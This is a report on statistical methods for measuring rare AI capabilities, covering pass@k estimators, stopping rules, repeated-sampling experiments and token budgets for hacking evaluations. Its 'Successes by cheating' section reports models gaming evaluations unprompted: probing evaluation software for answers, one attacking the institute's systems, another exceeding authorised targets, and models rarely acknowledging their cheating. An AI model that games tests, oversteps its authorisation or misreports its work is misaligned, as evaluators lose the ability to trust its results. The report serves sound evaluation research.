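Kazdan and colleagues also recommend making more attempts at the hardest tasks. For a simpler estimator, they derive an ideal number of attempts at a task with success rate p, proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To predict success in k = 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would concentrate on tasks with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000. Evaluators don't know the success rates in advance, so the practical version repeatedly picks the task that looks hardest. In simulations, this helped a great deal when one task had a success rate of 1 in 10,000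 and the rest had rates between 10% and 30%. They had difficulty isolating the benefit in the real datasets. The practical version can also use many attempts on impossible tasks, since these look the same as very hard ones.

All these predictions assume independent attempts, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. Broadwater points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) that shared conditions on the servers running a model could also make its responses correlated.

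### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

When the danger comes from one unusually effective prompt among many, the highest success rate of any prompt matters more than the average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test only hundreds of prompts to forecast the highest success rate among tens of thousands.

Evaluators can start by measuring the probability that each prompt produces a specified behaviour. For a fixed piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the text to appear. They can therefore measure a probability of one in a million with a single pass through the model, whereas an evaluator who only counted successes in a few attempts would almost certainly see none.

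The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds grows linearly with log n when n is large enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant factor, where p is the best prompt's probability of success. If one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4, then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third twice more gives a forecast of 0.2% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the best in 100,000.

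Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tested method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This is an advantage when an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

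Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. The test prompts also have to come from the same source as the prompts in use, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt. Applying the method to agents would be harder. An agent can break into a network by many routes, so the probability of any single piece of text doesn't measure the probability of success. The evaluator would have to estimate each probability of success from repeated runs, which would require most of the computation the method was meant to save.

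### Splitting a task into milestones

A model that never finishes a long task may still complete some of its steps. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) used these steps to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. If the model never completed the whole task, they divided it into milestones, started the model at each one as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the milestones' success rates.

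For a task with two milestones, each with a 5% success rate, the overall rate is 1 in 400. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would see no successes 78% of the time. Running each milestone 100 times would use roughly the same resources, since each is only part of the task, and would almost always produce successes at both. Multiplying the two measured rates gives an estimate of the overall rate with about a tenth of the variance of one from whole-task runs.

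The multiplication is valid only if every successful route passes through the milestones in order. Other researchers later tried the method on ten tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared its estimates with 100 complete runs of each task. The estimates were generally accurate when they counted a run as successful only if the model completed every milestone in order. When they accepted any run with the right final answer, the method tended to underestimate success, and the measured rate was outside its 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks.

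The models had found ways round the milestones. One milestone involved a problem with 12 possible answers, so a model that failed the previous steps could still guess correctly one time in 12. The estimates also depended on the starting point. For one task with a true success rate of 1%, replacing the model's own, rather poor, solution to an earlier step with a human-written one raised the estimate to 4.3%. The method probably works best on tasks with only one sensible order, such as downloading a program, creating an account with it and then generating an address. Breaking into a network rarely has only one sensible order, and an evaluator would want to know if a model found an unexpected route.

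If a model could not complete even one milestone, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step the model produces N possible actions, ranked by the probability it assigns to them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems likely to help. Choosing the action ranked i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so choosing the first action divides the estimate by 2, the second by 6 and the third by 12.

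These factors measure how much the expert helped, but they are a poor guide to the model's own success rate. Even when the expert always picks the model's first choice, the estimate halves at every step, so ten trivial steps that the model would almost always complete alone would reduce it by a factor of 1,024. A different expert might also choose different actions. The result may be useful for ranking how close two models are to completing the same task, but an evaluator who treats it as a probability could badly underestimate the danger.

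### How long a "never solved" label lasts

Evaluators and researchers often label a task unsolved after a fixed number of failures and then conclude that the model can't do it. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, modified versions of a coding agent had eight more runs at each of the 83 tasks the original had never solved, and they solved seven of those tasks at least once. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because a task with a 10% success rate goes unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time.

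Allowing more attempts reveals some missed capabilities, but fewer than one might expect. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) examined 20 prompts for which an image-generating model had produced no correct image in up to 128 attempts, but a further-trained version had. With 1,024 attempts, the original model succeeded on ten of these prompts. It may have succeeded on more, because the automated judges reject some correct images and the researchers checked by hand only the images the judges had passed.

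Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how well such labels repeat when the model stays the same. They gave a small language model 1,023 mathematics problems and labelled a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts, that meant no more than three successes, so the label covered rarely solved problems as well as unsolved ones. When they tested the same model twice, about 80% of the problems labelled difficult in at least one test had the label in both, and the rest had it in only one through chance alone.

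With 128 attempts, the overlap rose to 88%. Chakma and colleagues estimated that 90% would take 242 attempts per problem and 95% would take 2,111. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they don't transfer to other models or tests, though the method of calculating them might. The researchers estimated the spread of success rates from their data and predicted the overlap for 40 and 64 attempts before running those tests. Both results fell within the predicted intervals.

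The same study also set aside 218 problems that the model seemed unable to solve because it had earned no reward on them in at least one of five training runs. In a later test with 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

A single success on a retest is equally weak evidence that the model has improved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates how often an unchanged model would go from no successes to at least one between two rounds of 256 attempts by chance. If the model succeeds once across both rounds, that success is as likely to fall in the second round as in the first. Five successes would all fall in the second round only 3% of the time.

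Selecting tasks because a model succeeded on them creates the opposite error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that one version of a model had solved at least once in 16 attempts and two other versions had not. The successful version's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in those 16 attempts, but 3.6% with 256 attempts. An evaluator who notices a rare success should estimate its rate from fresh attempts, because the rate in the original attempts will tend to be too high.

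### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Running every task a fixed number of times wastes attempts on tasks whose results are already clear. UK AISI's free software package, optstop, checks results as they arrive and stops testing where more attempts would add little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. A hierarchical model estimates the success rate for a group of tasks and a 97% credible interval, which is a range that, according to the model, has a 97% chance of containing the true rate. In the standard example, testing stops when the interval is narrower than five percentage points. A second rule ends testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Similar rules apply to repeated attempts at a single task.

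A run of failures soon produces a narrow interval near zero, whether the model is incapable or merely hasn't succeeded yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The actual interval must then be narrower than one percentage point, and the second rule becomes five times as strict.

Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, usually ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. Every planned trial was run, and the software recorded where it would have stopped. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends this procedure to evaluators who want to try the package without risking their data. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a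 scale from 0 to 1. The savings were largest for tasks with continuous scores. For pass-or-fail tasks, which are more like most hacking exercises, they were between 59% and 84%.

None of the nine settings tested the safeguard for rare successes. The lowest success rate was about 5%, from an older OpenAI model on difficult mathematics problems, well above the 1% at which the fivefold factor applies. Pilditch checked the safeguard in an appendix, using simulated results. In the hardest case, where the actual success rate was 0.65%, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the factor was left out, compared with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8% when it was included.

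That check raised the threshold for applying the factor from 1% to 10%. An early estimate of 2.7% falls between the two, so with the standard 1% threshold, the factor might not have prevented the early stop. The simulation shows that the factor helps once it applies, but not how reliably it will apply in a real evaluation.

A precise estimate of a model's average success rate also doesn't establish that the model lacks a capability. An interval from 0 to 5% is narrow enough for many comparisons between models, but a model at the top of that interval would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At the top of an interval from 0 to 1%, the chance would still be 63%. For numerical reasons, optstop's model keeps every task's success rate at 0.25% or higher. At that rate, 1,000 attempts produce at least one success 92% of the time, so the package can't support a claim that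 a model would fail all 1,000. Pilditch warns that the intervals may miss the true rate more often than they should when that rate is close to zero.

Cruder stopping rules are easier to get wrong. UK AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect evaluation software, lists skipping a task's remaining repeats after consistent failures as a common use of early stopping. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 20 attempts at each question and solved 19 of the questions only one to three times. If an evaluator had stopped whenever the first five attempts at a question failed, they would have had a 40% chance of recording a question with three successes in 20 as unsolved, and a 75% chance for a question with one success.

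### Why the rule must come before the results

An evaluator who decides when to stop after looking at the results can reach a false conclusion even if every calculation is correct. An evaluator who chooses the number of attempts beforehand can conclude with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5% if the model has no successes in 59 attempts, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124.

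Suppose the evaluator plans 59 attempts, sees a success, and extends the test to 93, then sees another success and extends it to 124. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would pass at one of these three points about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Each extension gives the model another chance to pass, so further extensions would raise the error rate more.

Evaluators can still check results during testing if they plan for it. Sequential tests, which statisticians developed for quality control, limit the total risk of error by setting in advance when to check the results and which results end the test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, argues for using these tests in AI evaluation, with stopping criteria suited to the purpose of the evaluation. If the only question is whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, one sensible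 criterion is to stop at the first verified success. Estimating how often the model succeeds would require more attempts.

Bayesian methods are less sensitive to the stopping rule. If the prior is fixed, the posterior depends on the prior and the observed results, not on why the evaluator stopped. Pilditch relies on this principle for the optstop package's estimates across groups of tasks. The principle doesn't strictly apply to the estimates for single tasks, because optstop adjusts their prior as results come in. This adjustment fades with more attempts.

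The principle doesn't protect against an evaluator who chooses the prior after seeing the failures. After 30 failures, switching from a uniform prior to the sceptical one would cut the estimated chance of success in the next 100 attempts from 76% to 2.4%. The principle also doesn't guarantee that evaluators who stop as soon as a model looks safe will be wrong only 5% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to write down the prior, the required precision and the maximum number of attempts before they start. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations' differing attempt budgets make their models hard to compare, and they likewise call for safety results at budgets fixed in advance.

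## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

When attempts need little compute and a verifier can check them, evaluators can run thousands of attempts instead of predicting the results. Researchers have done this mostly with mathematics and programming problems. Their results give some idea of how many solvable tasks a model fails when it gets only a few attempts, and which tasks it still fails after thousands.

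### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using five sets of tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. CodeContests contains problems from programming competitions. SWE-bench Lite contains real bug reports, which a model has to resolve by editing the software's code.

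The researchers made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets, using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model. An attempt at SWE-bench Lite involves many steps and costs more, so they made 250 attempts per bug, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. They then measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one attempt. Coverage is pass@k averaged over a set of problems.

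The DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Even a few repeats changed the ranking of models. In five attempts, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o (24.0%) or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%) fixed in one, for less than a third of the price.

A hundred attempts left many solvable problems unsolved. The smaller Llama model solved 82.9% of the MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000, so the additional attempts solved about nine in ten of the remaining problems. Weaker models made larger relative gains. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with more attempts.

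None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. This puts their success rate per problem below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

The larger Llama model solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems at least once, and the answer key was wrong for that one. The CodeContests tests also had faults. For 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

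### Repeated attempts with the models of 2026

Stronger models still gain from repeated attempts, though they have less room to improve. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks in TBLite and 89 harder ones in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models were GLM-5.2, which is one of the strongest models with published weights, and Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device.

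OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for up to four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gave Astra three attempts at each of several kinds of software development task, including 29 that involve games.

| Model and test | Attempts | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
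|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 32 | 55.1% | 84.0% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 32 | 42.0% | 85.0% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | 21.6% | 56.2% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 4 | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 4 | 88.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, CUA-SWE games | 3 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 76% |

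The last column shows the pass@k calculated from the single-attempt score. The measured figures are lower because the failures cluster on particular tasks. On the CUA-SWE games, Astra solved 11 tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved ten tasks on all three attempts. Astra later solved seven of the 18 tasks it had failed at first, so concluding after one attempt that it couldn't do them would have been wrong for at least 39% of them. The other 11 tasks may be beyond Astra in this set-up, but three failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 63%.

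With 32 attempts, the differences between models on a single task become much clearer. Suvarna and colleagues describe one Terminal-Bench task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved and GLM-5.2 solved 26 times. On another, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once and GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. The researchers also asked each model to estimate its chance of success before starting, and both estimated 88% on the task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a small model's own forecast to decide whether more attempts are worthwhile.

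### The FrontierMath ceiling

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good test of whether AI has reached its limit when coverage stops rising with more attempts. Its first three tiers range from difficult undergraduate work to early doctoral research. Tier 4 is harder still, and mathematicians typically spent weeks on the research behind each problem.

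Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated this decline and guessed that GPT-5 would never reach 50%, even with unlimited runs. Counting every run of every model it had on file, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that this total would stay below 70% even if all those models were rerun indefinitely.

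As a check, the researcher picked ten unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to solve many of the remaining problems a few times in a hundred, but the result is weak evidence about rarer successes. If GPT-5 had a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on all ten problems, it would fail all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. The ten problems were also unusually hard, since no other model had solved them either. Epoch AI acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish a small success rate from zero, and that the curve might keep rising very slowly.

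The estimate was explicitly about 2025 models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, a level that GPT-5 was not expected to reach with any number of attempts.

Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 changed even faster. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that 35% of the problems had been solved by at least one model after a run by GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 raised that share to 42%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved.

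The 70% estimate and the 97.6% score come from different tiers, but Tier 4 is the harder one, so comparing them understates the advance. Epoch AI also revised Tier 4 in June 2026, correcting 12 problems and removing seven, which left 43. The revision can't explain the rise, because only 20 problems had a recorded success when GPT-5.4 came out. Even if all 20 remained and earlier models had actually solved all 12 corrected problems, the total would be 32 out of 43, or 74%.

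A crude mathematical model in Epoch AI's analysis helps explain why such ceilings move so quickly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an AI model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of a success. A successor that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve the problem in 35% of attempts, about 350 times as often, although it is less than twice as reliable at each step.

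The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who contributed one of the problems that GPT-5.4 was first to solve, wrote *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. The paper examines eleven attempts by a language model at a problem with seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt reached the right answer, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. A pass-or-fail score does not capture this partial progress, which may be the best sign that the next model will succeed.

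New tools can also help models solve problems that they don't solve through repetition alone. Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other recorded run had solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 such problems.

Predictions from easier tasks can also be too low. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems and found that models released after September 2024 did better on the hardest problems than their results on easy and medium ones predicted. The gain was equivalent to raising the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. The hacking-related results on SRE-Bench are consistent with this, as Astra solved far more tasks in one attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol did in four.

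In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. Given what happened to Tier 4, a score of zero is not enough evidence to forecast that AI systems will remain unable to solve these problems.

### Right answers by luck

More attempts also produce more lucky successes. FrontierMath limits this problem by using answers that are hard to guess, typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions. Many other tests have short answers, which are easier to guess.

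*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A small Qwen model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 values would give a 97% chance of getting any given problem right within 100 attempts, so the model's result is very weak evidence that it can do probability.

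The remedy Dragoi and colleagues propose is Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Suppose one model succeeds half the time on every problem, and another always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model covers every problem when τ is 20% and none when τ is 80%, while the second covers half in both cases. When Dragoi and colleagues tested the Qwen model on a harder version of the probability problems, its coverage dropped sharply once they required a success rate of just 2.5%.

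A minimum share of correct attempts removes lucky guesses only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing, which is about 3.3% with 30 equally likely answers. It also removes real but rare successes. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 15 correct answers to GSM8K problems that the smaller Llama model solved at most 10% of the time. Three of the answers were to the problem with the wrong answer key, and 11 of the other 12 had sound reasoning. A minimum of 10% would have discarded all 11.

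Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the standard estimator for pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning.

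That judge's assessment of the reasoning can depend on whether the final answer is correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by inserting errors into either the reasoning or the final answer. Two of the judge models approved far less often when the final answer was wrong. The paper also found that the average gap between CoT-Pass@K and ordinary pass@k shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models. This may be because newer models reason better, but either way the extra check now changes the score very little.

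Programming tests have a similar weakness. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so an incorrect fix might pass by luck. Removing these problems left their overall results much the same.

### Successes by cheating

When a hacking exercise hides a long random string, a model has almost no chance of guessing it but may find it in a way the exercise was not meant to allow. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the evaluation software for leaks of the answer.

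UK AISI used a language model to look for such behaviour in its 2026 analysis of cyber evaluations. All five models it examined attempted to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
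| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The figures include both successful and failed attempts to cheat. UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those results include a success achieved through undetected cheating.

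If an evaluation accepts every success its verifier reports, successful cheats raise the measured success rate, and more attempts make a false success more likely. Suppose a model tries to cheat in one run in ten, and one in a hundred of those tries obtains the flag. The false success rate is then 0.1% per run. A model that could never do the task honestly would have about a 1% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000 attempts.

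Evaluators need to inspect what the model did in each successful run, because asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Inspection is manageable when successes are rare. If three of a thousand attempts succeed, evaluators have only three transcripts to read.

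Once evaluators have found the cheating, they must then decide how to score it. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, faced this problem when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

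Scoring a cheating run as a failure prevents false successes but can make the model look weaker than it is, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task is probably better. In a cyber evaluation, cheating may also be evidence of a dangerous skill. One model that UK AISI tested on an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an external service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. If it had got in, that would not have shown that it could solve the task, but it would have been alarming evidence that it could hack.

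Rates of cheating also differ enough between models to distort comparisons. In OpenAI's test of how models respond to difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. If two such models have the same pass@100, the one that cheats less may be more capable.

### Is one success in 1,000 a capability?

Researchers disagree about how to describe a model that solves a task legitimately but only once in 1,000 attempts. Epoch AI would count the task as "within reach", and gives the example of a ten-step problem that a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving. Its reason is partly that this helps with forecasting, because if a model can produce the right ideas even once, a later model is more likely to produce them reliably. Brown and colleagues add the practical argument that if a verifier can pick out the one correct attempt,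 the user has a solved problem and the 999 failures only add expense.

Dragoi and colleagues reply that pass@k at large k does not distinguish capability from chance, since almost any model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). For k = 1,000, about 95% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.3%, so the measure barely depends on whether a model solves a task reliably. Brown and colleagues accept the point about unlimited attempts, and say that repeated sampling matters only when it improves coverage within a feasible budget.

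For dangerous capabilities, the objection that a success may have been luck is strongest when answers are easy to guess. On a question with 30 equally likely answers, a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts does much worse than random guessing. If the answer is a long random string hidden inside a protected system, luck is not a plausible explanation for a correct answer, and one genuine success shows that the model can find a way in.

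Whether the budget is feasible depends on the task. At the prices Brown and colleagues paid for the DeepSeek model, 1,000 attempts at one software bug would cost about $7. If each attempt used the full $300 allowed per problem in *FrontierMath Erdős*, 1,000 attempts would cost $300,000, which a government could afford but most individuals could not. So Epoch AI's broader definition seems safer for tasks that are cheap to attempt and easy to check, while a minimum success rate is more reasonable when attempts are expensive or the user can't recognise a success.

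One success in 1,000 attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. For an even chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker would need about 27,000 attempts at the lower rate but only about 125 at the higher one.

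## Experiments that give each attempt a larger budget

Repeated attempts can reveal a capability only if each attempt is long enough for the model to finish. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

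Going by these results, if an evaluator had capped every attempt at 10 million tokens, all of them would have failed, whether there were ten or 10,000. After 300 failures, the 1% upper limit on the success rate would apply only to attempts of that length. UK AISI later saw one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finish the attack in six of ten attempts.

The per-attempt success rate therefore depends on the token budget. If p(b) is the success rate with a budget of b tokens, pass@k becomes

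1 − (1 − p(b))^k

If p(b), the chance that a single attempt with budget b succeeds, is zero, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is zero for every k, and only a larger b can change it. If p(b) is small but not zero, longer attempts or more attempts can raise the chance of success, and the evaluator has to decide which is the better use of the tokens.

Some newer tests need even larger budgets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of those runs would have failed under a cap of 50 million tokens.

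Some models still do poorly with a large budget. On The Last Ones, UK AISI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and its average progress stalled at step 11. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached only step 17 on average with the same limit, but the US standards agency NIST found that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

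Evaluators can make a rough estimate of the budget a task needs from how long it would take a skilled person. For 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, UK AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. Tokens grew with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens.

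UK AISI also gives rules of thumb: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply much faster growth than the exponent does. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one, but the rules of thumb imply about a thousand times as many. They are probably safe only as very rough orders of magnitude.

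Other researchers disagree about whether token use grows faster or slower than human time. *Think Fast* (2026) found that models used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens on tasks that took humans ten times as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used mathematical programming puzzles, found that for most models the tokens per success grew more slowly than human solving time. That result covers only puzzles that a model solved fairly reliably, so it may not hold for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where a false negative is most likely.

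Suppose a model needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, and evaluators want to set a budget for a 20-hour task. An exponent of 0.7 gives 16 million tokens, an exponent of 1 gives 40 million, and the steeper relationship in *Think Fast* gives about 68 million. No model would have finished The Last Ones on the smallest of these budgets. UK AISI's relationship describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, so an evaluator who wants to see typical successes needs to allow more.

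### Gains on seven tests

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a larger budget helps in several fields. In their main experiment, they tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five tests: FrontierMath, HealthBench, two sets of software tasks (Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro) and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many academic fields.

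Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. The researchers compared its score at the budget published evaluations usually allow with its score at a larger budget. For the two software tests, published evaluations limit time or turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result), so the researchers converted those limits into tokens.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points | Gain scaled to a tenfold increase in budget |
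|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. Terminal-Bench's gain was small, but its budget rose by only about a third. Scaled to a tenfold increase, its gain is close to that of FrontierMath. HealthBench's budget rose 625-fold and its score barely moved, which is good evidence that longer runs don't help on those questions, at least with this scaffold. The models answered them without tools and had no way to test an answer, whereas a model writing code can run it and fix what fails.

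The FrontierMath result is much less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The problems were also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. They treated a curve as flat if, at the rate of the last doubling, a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000. Results on FrontierMath were mixed, with the two oldest models levelling off sooner than the newer ones. With 12 problems and five attempts at each, though, one late success adds 1.7 points, which alone is enough to make a curve count as rising.

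For hacking, the researchers reused UK AISI's earlier results from 71 exercises and The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons: Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. These tests used a similar procedure, but some of the models were different and they always received feedback, so the results can't be compared cleanly with those from the other five.

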